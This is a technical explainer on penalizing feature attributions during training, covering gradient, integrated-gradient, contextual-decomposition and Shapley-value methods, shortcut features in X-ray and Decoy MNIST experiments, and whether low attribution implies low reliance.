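# Training models to satisfy feature-attribution constraints, and whether attributions can be gamed

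## Attributions, reliance and the argument for penalizing attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to one output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels and the scores form a heatmap; for a credit model, the features are entries such as income and age. Engineers mostly use attributions to inspect a finished model. Some also use them in training, by adding a loss term that grows as the attributions depart from what people think the model should use. This would be an easy way to correct a model that relies on the wrong features, but the term might change the scores without changing what the model relies on.

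The usual example is a chest X-ray classifier that detects the hospital instead of the disease. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. Ranking patients from the first two systems by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

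A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps were brightest on features such as the token. These heatmaps show that the token helps identify the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it, because they come from a different network. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested networks for COVID-19 more directly. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative radiograph, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

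A shortcut feature, like the token, predicts the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter. A trainer who knows about the feature can draw a mask for each radiograph, marking the pixels that the classifier should not use, and then penalize any attribution to those pixels.

### Attribution formulas

Let $f$ be a model that outputs one number, such as a score for pneumonia, and let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $f(x)$, relative to a reference input $x'$. The reference input represents the absence of the features, and for images it is often all black.

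The simplest attribution is the gradient:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates gradient attribution using linear models. In a linear model with score $w \cdot x + b$, the size of the weight $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The paper's heatmaps use the gradient's absolute value. The method uses no reference input, and the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the image.

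Gradient times input multiplies by the feature's value:

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. This method and the plain gradient can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, 10 against 1.05. With 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much one more dollar in each investment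 would add to the predicted capital, while gradient times input measures how much the dollars already invested contribute to it.

Both formulas fail where the model is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is constant after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although the output is 1 and would be 0 at $x = 0$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual one:

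$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

How the sum divides among the features still depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each feature. With (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. The same model would therefore satisfy a constraint requiring zero attribution on the first feature with the second reference, but violate it with the first.

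*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among its inputs roughly in proportion to their weighted activations. Some researchers also use attention weights as attributions. A transformer computes these weights on every forward pass to set how much each token's representation contributes to another's. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added.

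### Reliance

The trainer of the X-ray classifier cares about the token's effect on the output. A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes, over a stated set of inputs, when we change that feature and hold the others fixed. This definition involves intervening on the model's input, which is different from observing it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, in data where both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always equal each other. The output averages 1 among the cases with $x_2 = 1$, against ½ overall, so $x_2$ looks informative. But if we set $x_2$ to 1 in every case and leave $x_1$ alone, the average stays at ½ because the model ignores $x_2$.

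*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) prefers attributions that are true to the model over those that are true to the data when the aim is to explain the model itself. In a test on a model of loan default, it replaced applicants' features with their average values, starting with those an attribution ranked highest. The predicted odds of default fell far more when the ranking was based on intervention than when it was based on observation.

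The "stated set of inputs" in the definition matters as much as the intervention. One way to turn reliance on feature $j$ into a number is

$$R_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X'_j, X_{-j}) - f(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $X$ is a random input, $X_{-j}$ is all of it except feature $j$, and $X'_j$ is a new value for that feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, set out two versions. The new value can come from the whole population, whatever the other features are, or only from values that occur together with the other features as they stand. In Janzing and colleagues' example the first version gives a reliance on $x_1$ of ¼, because half of all draws change $x_1$ and each change moves the output by 1. The second gives 0. Once $x_2$ is known, no other value of $x_1$ is realistic, so nothing can change. By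 that measure a model that simply copies $x_1$ relies on neither of its features.

The first version is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature, which seems to be what a trainer wants. But it runs the model on impossible inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model has to extrapolate to such people, so its output may have little to do with its output on real ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that this kind of shuffling exaggerates the importance of correlated features in random forests and neural networks, because much of the evaluation uses inputs far from the training data.

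Comparing averages over many inputs, instead of changing one input at a time, can miss a feature that the model relies on. *Null importance* (2026) defines the causal relevance of a feature as the largest change in the distribution of a response that comes from setting the feature to one value instead of another. If a model outputs 1 when two independent coin flips differ and 0 when they agree, the second coin has zero relevance by this definition, because setting it to heads or tails leaves the outputs half ones and half zeros. Yet changing that coin in any given input changes the output. Holding the rest of each input fixed avoids the problem.

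Neither set of inputs is right for every purpose. For the X-ray classifier, a sensible set is the radiographs in which a token from another hospital replaces the original. Such images may never occur in the training data, but they are possible and resemble what the classifier will encounter at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues used roughly this set in their marker-swap experiment.

### The penalty and its five premises

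Most attribution penalties fit one general loss. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, training examples $x^{(k)}$ and labels $y^{(k)}$, training minimizes

$$\sum_k \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\big) + \lambda \sum_k d\big(A(f_\theta, x^{(k)}),\, t^{(k)}\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary task loss. In the second, $A$ is the attribution, $t^{(k)}$ is a target chosen in advance, $d$ is a distance between the two, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes the common case, in which the target is zero for the features to avoid and the other attributions are left free. The penalty is then $\|A \odot m^{(k)}\|^2$, where the mask $m^{(k)}$ is 1 on the features to avoid and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Trainers rarely set targets for the relevant features,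 since nobody knows in advance how large those attributions should be.

This formula has no term for reliance. The optimizer lowers the number $A$ through whichever parameter change raises the task loss least. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) gives the reason to expect reliance to fall as well. If attributions accurately describe how a model works, then making them agree with what experts know should make the model's workings agree with it too. Applied to the token, this argument requires five premises.

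1. A low attribution means low reliance. The flat function above is already a counterexample for the gradient. Integrated gradients have counterexamples of their own. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), where $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line and gets the whole attribution. The second feature gets exactly 0, and yet setting it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

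2. The number computed in training is close to the attribution as defined. An integral needs many evaluations of the gradient, in practice 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues, and a penalty needs them for every example at every step of training. The temptation is to use fewer. A single evaluation at the input itself, with a zero reference, is just gradient times input, which in the flat example returns 0 where the true integrated gradient is 1.

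3. The attribution cannot be lowered while the outputs on real data stay as they were. Most small changes to the pixels of an X-ray lead to something that is no longer a real X-ray, and the labels say nothing about the output there. Gradients and reference inputs both bring in the model's behavior in that region. This premise is easy to confuse with the first, but it can fail even where low attribution and low reliance go together in ordinarily trained models. Ordinary training puts no pressure on the attribution. A penalty does, so it favors exactly those parameter settings in which the score is low, for whatever reason.

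4. A low value at the training inputs carries over to other inputs. Heo and colleagues fitted a small network to points in a plane and penalized the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. The boundary between the classes came out nearly vertical at every training point, just as the penalty required, and curved in between. Moving a point up or down could still change its class.

5. The feature's information does not come back by another route. Zech and colleagues divided NIH radiographs into 49 regions and found that on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A mask over the token leaves nearly all of those regions open. Cropping may not be enough either: in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), networks trained on images cropped to the lungs still learned to tell the data sources apart.

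If the first four premises hold, the classifier relies little on the token. The fifth is also needed to conclude that the classifier no longer uses the hospital, which is what the trainer wanted. If one of the five fails, the low penalty at the end of training is no evidence that reliance on the token has fallen. It may still have fallen in a particular model, and swapping tokens would show whether it did.

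### Reliance and better predictions

Lower reliance on a feature may not improve predictions. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did better on pooled images from its two training hospitals because it used information about which hospital each image came from. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled images but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, where that information cannot help because every image comes from the same hospital. A network without it would probably score worse on the pooled test.

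The same information should be useless or harmful at a new hospital, and some evidence supports this. Zech and colleagues assembled cohorts of 20,000 patients that varied in how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. The network scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana when the rates were equal. It scored 0.899 and 0.641 when the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH. The Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap. The experiment also changed the data rather than an attribution.

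Some shortcuts also work on data from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks used the patient's position in the image, and that this cue was related to the label in the same way in both of their datasets. Part of the accuracy at outside hospitals may therefore come from the shortcut, and a penalty that stopped a network from using it could lower the measured accuracy there too.

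## How attribution penalties are built into training

In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun added the size of a network's input gradients to its training loss and found that this can improve generalization. Their penalty treated all input features alike. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) applied it only to features that a person had marked as irrelevant, which made it a way to correct a model. Most later methods keep this scheme but change the attribution or the target.

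### Masked input gradients

For a classifier that gives probability $\hat{y}_c$ to class $c$, Ross and colleagues add this term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\lambda \sum_k \sum_i \Big( m^{(k)}_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_c \log \hat{y}_c(x^{(k)}) \Big)^2$$

The attribution is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. Log-probabilities worked best in practice, and summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

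The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. Practitioners normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but those data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that uses the shortcut scores well. Ross and colleagues instead raise $\lambda$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are roughly equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference. When $\lambda$ was much too large, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than random guessing.

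Ross and colleagues' main test, Decoy MNIST, became a standard one. It adds a gray square, 4 pixels by 4, to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In the training images the square's brightness is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a zero comes with a white square and a nine with a nearly black one. In the test images the brightness is random. Their network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% in testing on ordinary MNIST, but 99.6% in training and only 55% in testing on Decoy MNIST. With a mask over the squares, test accuracy returned to its ordinary level. Because the test images break the link between square and digit, this recovery is evidence that the network relied less on the squares, not just that its attributions changed.

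In a second experiment, without a decoy, Ross and colleagues joined measurements of irises to measurements of breast tumors, so that either set of features could predict the label. Networks trained without a mask averaged 92% accuracy, but this fell to 81% when the iris features were removed from the test data. Networks trained with a mask over the iris features scored almost the same with and without those features.

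Masking every example would take a lot of work, but a third experiment suggests that masking a few may be enough. In 5-by-5-pixel color images, two rules predicted the class equally well, one based on the corner pixels and one on the top row. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 5% of the images made the network learn the top-row rule instead, and 0.2% (50 images) was enough if every training batch included masked examples. However, Ross and colleagues judged which rule the network used by where its gradients were largest, and the penalty acts on those same gradients, a weakness the Decoy MNIST result doesn't share.

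### One training step by hand

A logistic model with two features shows how the penalty moves the weights. Let $x_1$ be the real feature and $x_2$ the decoy, with score $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and predicted probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The two training examples are (1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1) with label 0, so either feature alone is enough to classify them. Suppose earlier training has left the model relying mostly on the decoy, with $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 1.5$.

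If the attribution is the gradient of the score, the decoy's attribution is $w_2$ and the penalty is $\lambda w_2^2$. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 1. The score is 2 on the first example and −2 on the second, so the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.881. The derivative of the average task loss is therefore −(1 − 0.881) = −0.119 for both weights. The penalty adds 2 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3 to the derivative for $w_2$ and nothing to the derivative for $w_1$. One step of gradient descent gives:

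$$w_1 = 0.5 + 0.119 = 0.619$$

$$w_2 = 1.5 + 0.119 - 0.3 = 1.319$$

The decoy weight has fallen by more than $w_1$ has risen, so the probability of the correct label drops slightly, to 0.874. That makes the task loss steeper, and the next step raises $w_1$ by 0.126 instead of 0.119. The model thus comes to rely on the real feature in place of the decoy. The last column of the table gives the probability of the correct label for the input (1, −1) with label 1, where the decoy points to the wrong label.

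| Steps | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Correct label, training examples | Correct label, decoy reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Without the penalty, both weights would grow equally at each step, so the decoy weight would stay exactly 1 above the other and the last column would stay at 0.27, no matter how long training went on.

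The penalty works here because the attribution is the weight itself, so it can't fall unless the model's reliance on the feature falls too. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models. Penalties on the gradient, on gradient times input and on integrated gradients all reduce to a positive constant times the squared weight. They therefore select the same solutions, provided the task has a best solution that doesn't need the feature. This guarantee doesn't extend to nonlinear networks.

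The choice of which output to differentiate matters even in the linear case. Fel and colleagues describe Ross and colleagues' method as a penalty on the gradient of the loss. They show that with a squared-error loss, such a penalty equals the training error times the squared weight, so it vanishes whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if the model uses only the decoy. Ross and colleagues' published formula instead uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. In the two-class model above, that gradient with respect to the decoy is $(1 - 2p)\,w_2$, which is zero at the decision boundary, where $p = ½$, whatever the decoy weight is.

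### Differentiating a gradient

In a deep network the attribution depends on every layer. Software finds the gradient of the output by backpropagation: it computes the output layer by layer, then works back to the input, multiplying derivatives as it goes. To reduce the penalty, the optimizer also needs to know how that gradient changes with each parameter $\theta$, which is a second derivative:

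$$\frac{\partial^2 f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta \, \partial x_i}$$

The usual procedure is double backpropagation. The software records the first backward pass as if it were extra layers, then runs a second backward pass through the whole computation, without computing the full matrix of second derivatives.

Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, compares this to training a network of twice the depth, and counts the multiplications by a layer's weights. An ordinary training step on a network of $L$ layers needs $2L - 1$ of them. A step with a penalty on the gradient of the loss needs $4L - 1$, because the computations for the loss and the penalty share some results, and a penalty on another gradient needs up to $5L - 2$. For 16 layers, the counts are 31, 63 and up to 78. Measured slowdowns are similar. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*,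 found that Ross and colleagues' penalty made training on Decoy MNIST take 2.4 times as long.

Gradient penalties are harder to optimize in piecewise-linear networks. Most of the networks in these experiments use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, whose slope is 0 or 1 and whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Such a network is linear within each region of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. For a single unit, $f(x) = v \max(0, wx + b)$, the gradient is $vw$ while the unit is on, and the penalty is $(vw)^2$. Gradient descent can lower this penalty by shrinking $v$ or $w$. Lowering $b$ far enough would switch the unit off and reduce the penalty to zero, but the derivative of the penalty with respect to $b$ is zero, so the penalty does not push $b$ in that direction. A step driven by the task loss can also switch a unit on, which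 makes the penalty jump up.

Etmann shows that ReLU networks remain trainable because the input gradient depends on the weights, even though it doesn't depend on the biases within a linear region. The penalty for a single example jumps at certain parameter values, but these values differ between examples, so averaging over a batch makes the penalty much smoother.

### Integrated gradients with target values

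Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, replaced the gradient with integrated gradients and let the trainer set a target for chosen words. Their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$ and $t_i$ its target. The sum covers only words on a list that the trainer supplies.

One experiment used about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to train a classifier of toxic comments. Many of the comments that mention gay people are abusive, and the ordinary classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, against 8.5% for "I am straight". After training with a target attribution of zero for words that name identity groups, the probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%. The average attribution of "gay" on the test comments fell from 0.272 to 0.000.

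Artificial sentences that differ only in the identity word provide better evidence because they test reliance on that word directly. Liu and Avci used them to measure how far the false-positive rate for each identity word departed from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell from 2.77 to 0.01 with the penalty. The penalized classifier also did slightly better on ordinary comments, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.752, compared with 0.728 without it. Replacing every identity word with one placeholder removed the differences between groups but lowered F1 to 0.607. However, the penalized classifier gives little weight to an identity word even when the writer uses it as an insult.

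Integrated gradients made training much slower. When Liu and Avci evaluated the gradient at 50 points for each comment, training took 30 minutes instead of one. With ten points, it took six minutes. They also kept the penalty from updating the word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the network), partly because the second derivatives needed for those updates were slow to compute. The task loss could still change the embeddings.

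### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues avoided second derivatives by using an attribution that comes from the forward pass. Contextual decomposition takes a group of features, such as the pixels of a patch, and splits the network's output score into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$$

Here $\beta$ is the group's contribution and $\gamma$ is everything else. The method carries both parts through the network layer by layer, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate $\beta$. The penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta$ and its target.

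The main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colored patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by color instead of drawing masks by hand, and set the target for each patch to zero. On images without patches, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88, so the penalty gained little over that alternative. The test images also included no malignant lesions with patches, the case where reliance on patches would be dangerous. In heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that the penalty didn't act on, the patches received less attribution than before, which suggests that the model relied on them less.

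They also compared their method with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty and with expected gradients, a sampled version of integrated gradients described below. They used both Decoy MNIST and ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own color in training and the colors are inverted in testing.

| | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Contextual decomposition | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
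| Test accuracy, Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Test accuracy, ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0% | 10.0% |
| Seconds per pass, Decoy MNIST | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 17.8 |

All three penalties solve Decoy MNIST, where the square is always in a corner and never overlaps the digit. In ColorMNIST, the shortcut lies on the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can separate them. Rieger and colleagues penalized the contribution of single pixels, which carry color, but not of groups of pixels, because shape depends on groups. This helped, but accuracy was still only 31%. Expected gradients reached 10%, which is no better than guessing, and only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same output for every image, since a constant output satisfies any penalty whose targets are all zero.

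### Expected gradients and targets for whole patterns

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, made integrated gradients cheap enough for routine training. They average the attribution over reference inputs $x'$ drawn from the training data, and draw the position $\alpha$ along each line at random too:

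$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x', \alpha}\Big[(x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

This removes the need to choose one reference input. With an all-black reference, for instance, integrated gradients always assigns zero to black pixels. It also allows training with a single random draw per example at each step, because the errors average out over many steps. They don't average out exactly for every penalty. On average, the square of a single-draw estimate exceeds the square of the true attribution by the variance of the estimates, so a squared penalty also penalizes that variance.

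Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin-lesion comparison because they considered it too slow and thought it used too much memory. Erion and colleagues reran the experiment and found expected gradients faster than contextual decomposition when training the whole network with each method. They traced contextual decomposition's earlier speed advantage to freezing the early layers and computing those layers' outputs in advance. Contextual decomposition remains efficient when training adjusts only the last layers and requires attributions for only a few groups of features.

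Erion and colleagues call a penalty on attributions an attribution prior, and theirs need no target for any single feature. They describe the pattern that the attributions should form:

- For images, the penalty is the total difference between the attributions of neighboring pixels, which favors smooth heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one under heavy noise. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.
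- For gene data, the penalty favors similar attributions for genes that interact. It improved predictions of how leukemia patients' cells respond to drugs. A randomly rewired gene network brought no improvement, so the gain came from the biological information.
- For medical records, the penalty favors a few large attributions and many near zero. With only 100 patients to train on, it predicted ten-year survival better than the usual ways of making a network sparse.

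In their image experiments, Erion and colleagues penalized differences between neighboring attributions. A network can make these differences arbitrarily small without changing its predictions by scaling down all the attributions. For example, halving every class score halves the attributions but leaves the highest-scoring class the same. To prevent this, they divided each heatmap by its standard deviation before computing the penalty. This does not prevent gaming that changes the heatmap's pattern.

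### Targets learned from side information

Sometimes a trainer knows facts about the features but not which facts make a feature important. For a gene, these might include how often it mutates in tumors or how many other genes it interacts with. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, train a second network $g$ to turn such facts into a target. If $M$ holds the facts about every feature, the penalty is

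$$\lambda \sum_k \big\| A(f_\theta, x^{(k)}) - g(M) \big\|_1$$

Training alternates between one step on the predictor $f$ and one step on $g$. The attributions, which are expected gradients, and their targets move toward each other. A low penalty could therefore mean only that $g$ has learned to match the attributions $f$ would have had anyway, so the method has to be judged by accuracy.

The method reduced the squared error in predicting a marker of Alzheimer's disease from 0.78 to 0.67 on 1,742 brain tissue samples with data on 12,326 genes. It reduced the error in predicting the drug responses of 217 leukemia patients from 0.94 to 0.79. Replacing the gene facts with random numbers gave errors of 0.82 and 0.92, so the facts seem to matter. But each result is an average over only five splits of the data, and the standard errors in the Alzheimer's experiment are larger than the improvement.

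### Ignoring a feature and using a feature

Most of these penalties push an attribution toward zero, but a trainer could also push the attributions of relevant features up. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) calls the annotations for the first approach penalty masks and those for the second reward masks. On a Decoy MNIST image, a penalty mask covers the gray square, and a reward mask marks the features the network should use.

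Ross and colleagues preferred penalty masks partly because a target size is hard to choose, and partly because, in many models, even a relevant feature's gradient should be small for most inputs. If an image is clearly a 3, for example, slightly changing one stroke should hardly affect the output. Demanding large gradients would make the model sensitive in cases where it should be confident. An irrelevant feature, by contrast, should have zero attribution under almost any method.

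Liu and Avci's results show the problem with a positive target. They set the target to 1 for a list of swear words and insults. This clearly improved accuracy when they trained on 1% or 5% of the comments, but the benefit shrank with more data, as the ordinary classifier learned the words by itself. In many cases, the attributions stayed far below the target. With 1% of the data, the examples they list range from 0.035 to 0.142. Some comments can't sensibly meet the target. Integrated gradients must add up to the change in the predicted probability, which is at most 1, so if a comment contains two listed words with attributions of 1 each, the attributions of the other words must add up to −1 or less.

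Rieger and colleagues raised the attribution of race in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, so that the network could interpret the other features differently for each racial group. The share of Black defendants whom it wrongly marked as future offenders fell from 47% to 39%, and the share of white defendants fell from 22% to 20%. Hiding race from the network narrowed the gap less, with shares of 44% and 23%.

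A trainer can also favor a feature by penalizing attribution to everything else, which avoids having to choose a positive target value. In the small color images, Ross and colleagues penalized attribution to all pixels except the corners, and the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples instead of almost 10,000. A box drawn around the object in a photograph can serve the same purpose. The person marking the favored region must take more care with this approach, because any relevant feature left outside is penalized too.

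## What the Shapley axioms guarantee

All of these penalties assume that a low attribution means low reliance. Shapley values don't guarantee this, even though a theorem from game theory shows that they are the only scores with four reasonable properties. One of these properties is that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero. A penalty needs the converse, that a feature with a score of zero has no effect, which doesn't follow from the four properties.

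### The formula and the axioms

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how a group of players who earn a payoff together could divide it among themselves. To apply his answer to a model, let $N$ be the set of its $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The rule that gives $v(S)$ for every set is the value function. Now add the features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in $v$ at the moment $i$ arrives:

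$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders, so the formula is short:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

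- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set have the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any set has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each feature's value is the sum of its values under the two.

Shapley proved that no other way of assigning scores satisfies all four axioms for every value function. Sarpong and Commey outline the argument. Suppose a value function is 1 when $S$ contains every member of some group $T$, and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, features outside $T$ get nothing. By symmetry and efficiency, the members of $T$ get equal shares of $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such functions, so additivity determines the scores for all the others.

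The proof also shows that a feature's Shapley value is the sum of the whole of any effect it has alone, half of any effect it has jointly with one other feature, a third of any effect it has jointly with two others, and so on. Some of these effects can be negative, so the shares can cancel out.

Additivity is the least intuitive axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without it, the axioms also allow other scoring rules, including one that gives the same score to every feature that matters in a linear model, regardless of its weight.

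### One model, several Shapley values

The theorem gives one solution for one value function, but a trained model doesn't determine its value function. A network that takes $n$ features has no output for an input with some of them missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several versions:

- In the single-reference version, missing features take their values from one reference input $x'$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
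- In the marginal version, missing features take their values from random training examples, whatever the known features are: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- In the conditional version, missing features take only values that occur together with the known ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ from the first section shows how much this choice matters. Its two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Janzing and colleagues work out its marginal and conditional Shapley values. The table gives these for the input (1, 1), along with the Shapley values for a single reference of (0, 0).

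| Version | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in $v(\{2\})$, because observing $x_2 = 1$ reveals $x_1$ but setting $x_2 = 1$ doesn't. So the conditional version splits the credit equally, even though the model ignores $x_2$.

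This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, though it appears to. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axioms apply to $v$, which in the conditional version depends on whether $x_2$ is known, but the user cares about $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi make the same point with the model $f(x, y) = y^2$, which doesn't depend on $x$. In nearly all of their examples, $x = 1$ and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in a rare example $x = y = 5$. For that example, the conditional version gives 11.25 to each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other. They also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model gave seven of the ten features a weight of zero, but all seven had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

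Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of versions makes the appeal to uniqueness "meaningless". Each version is the unique solution for its own value function, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one value function. They offer a better-founded result for the single-reference version, using axioms about the model $f$ itself. The single-reference version is the only method that satisfies dummy, linearity, symmetry and two more conditions: changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, and if the model's output never decreases as a feature grows, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. But if they replace the last condition with one about proportional shares, the unique method is integrated gradients. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at the input (5, 1) with reference (0, 0), the Shapley values are 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36.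 In both results, the user still has to choose the reference input.

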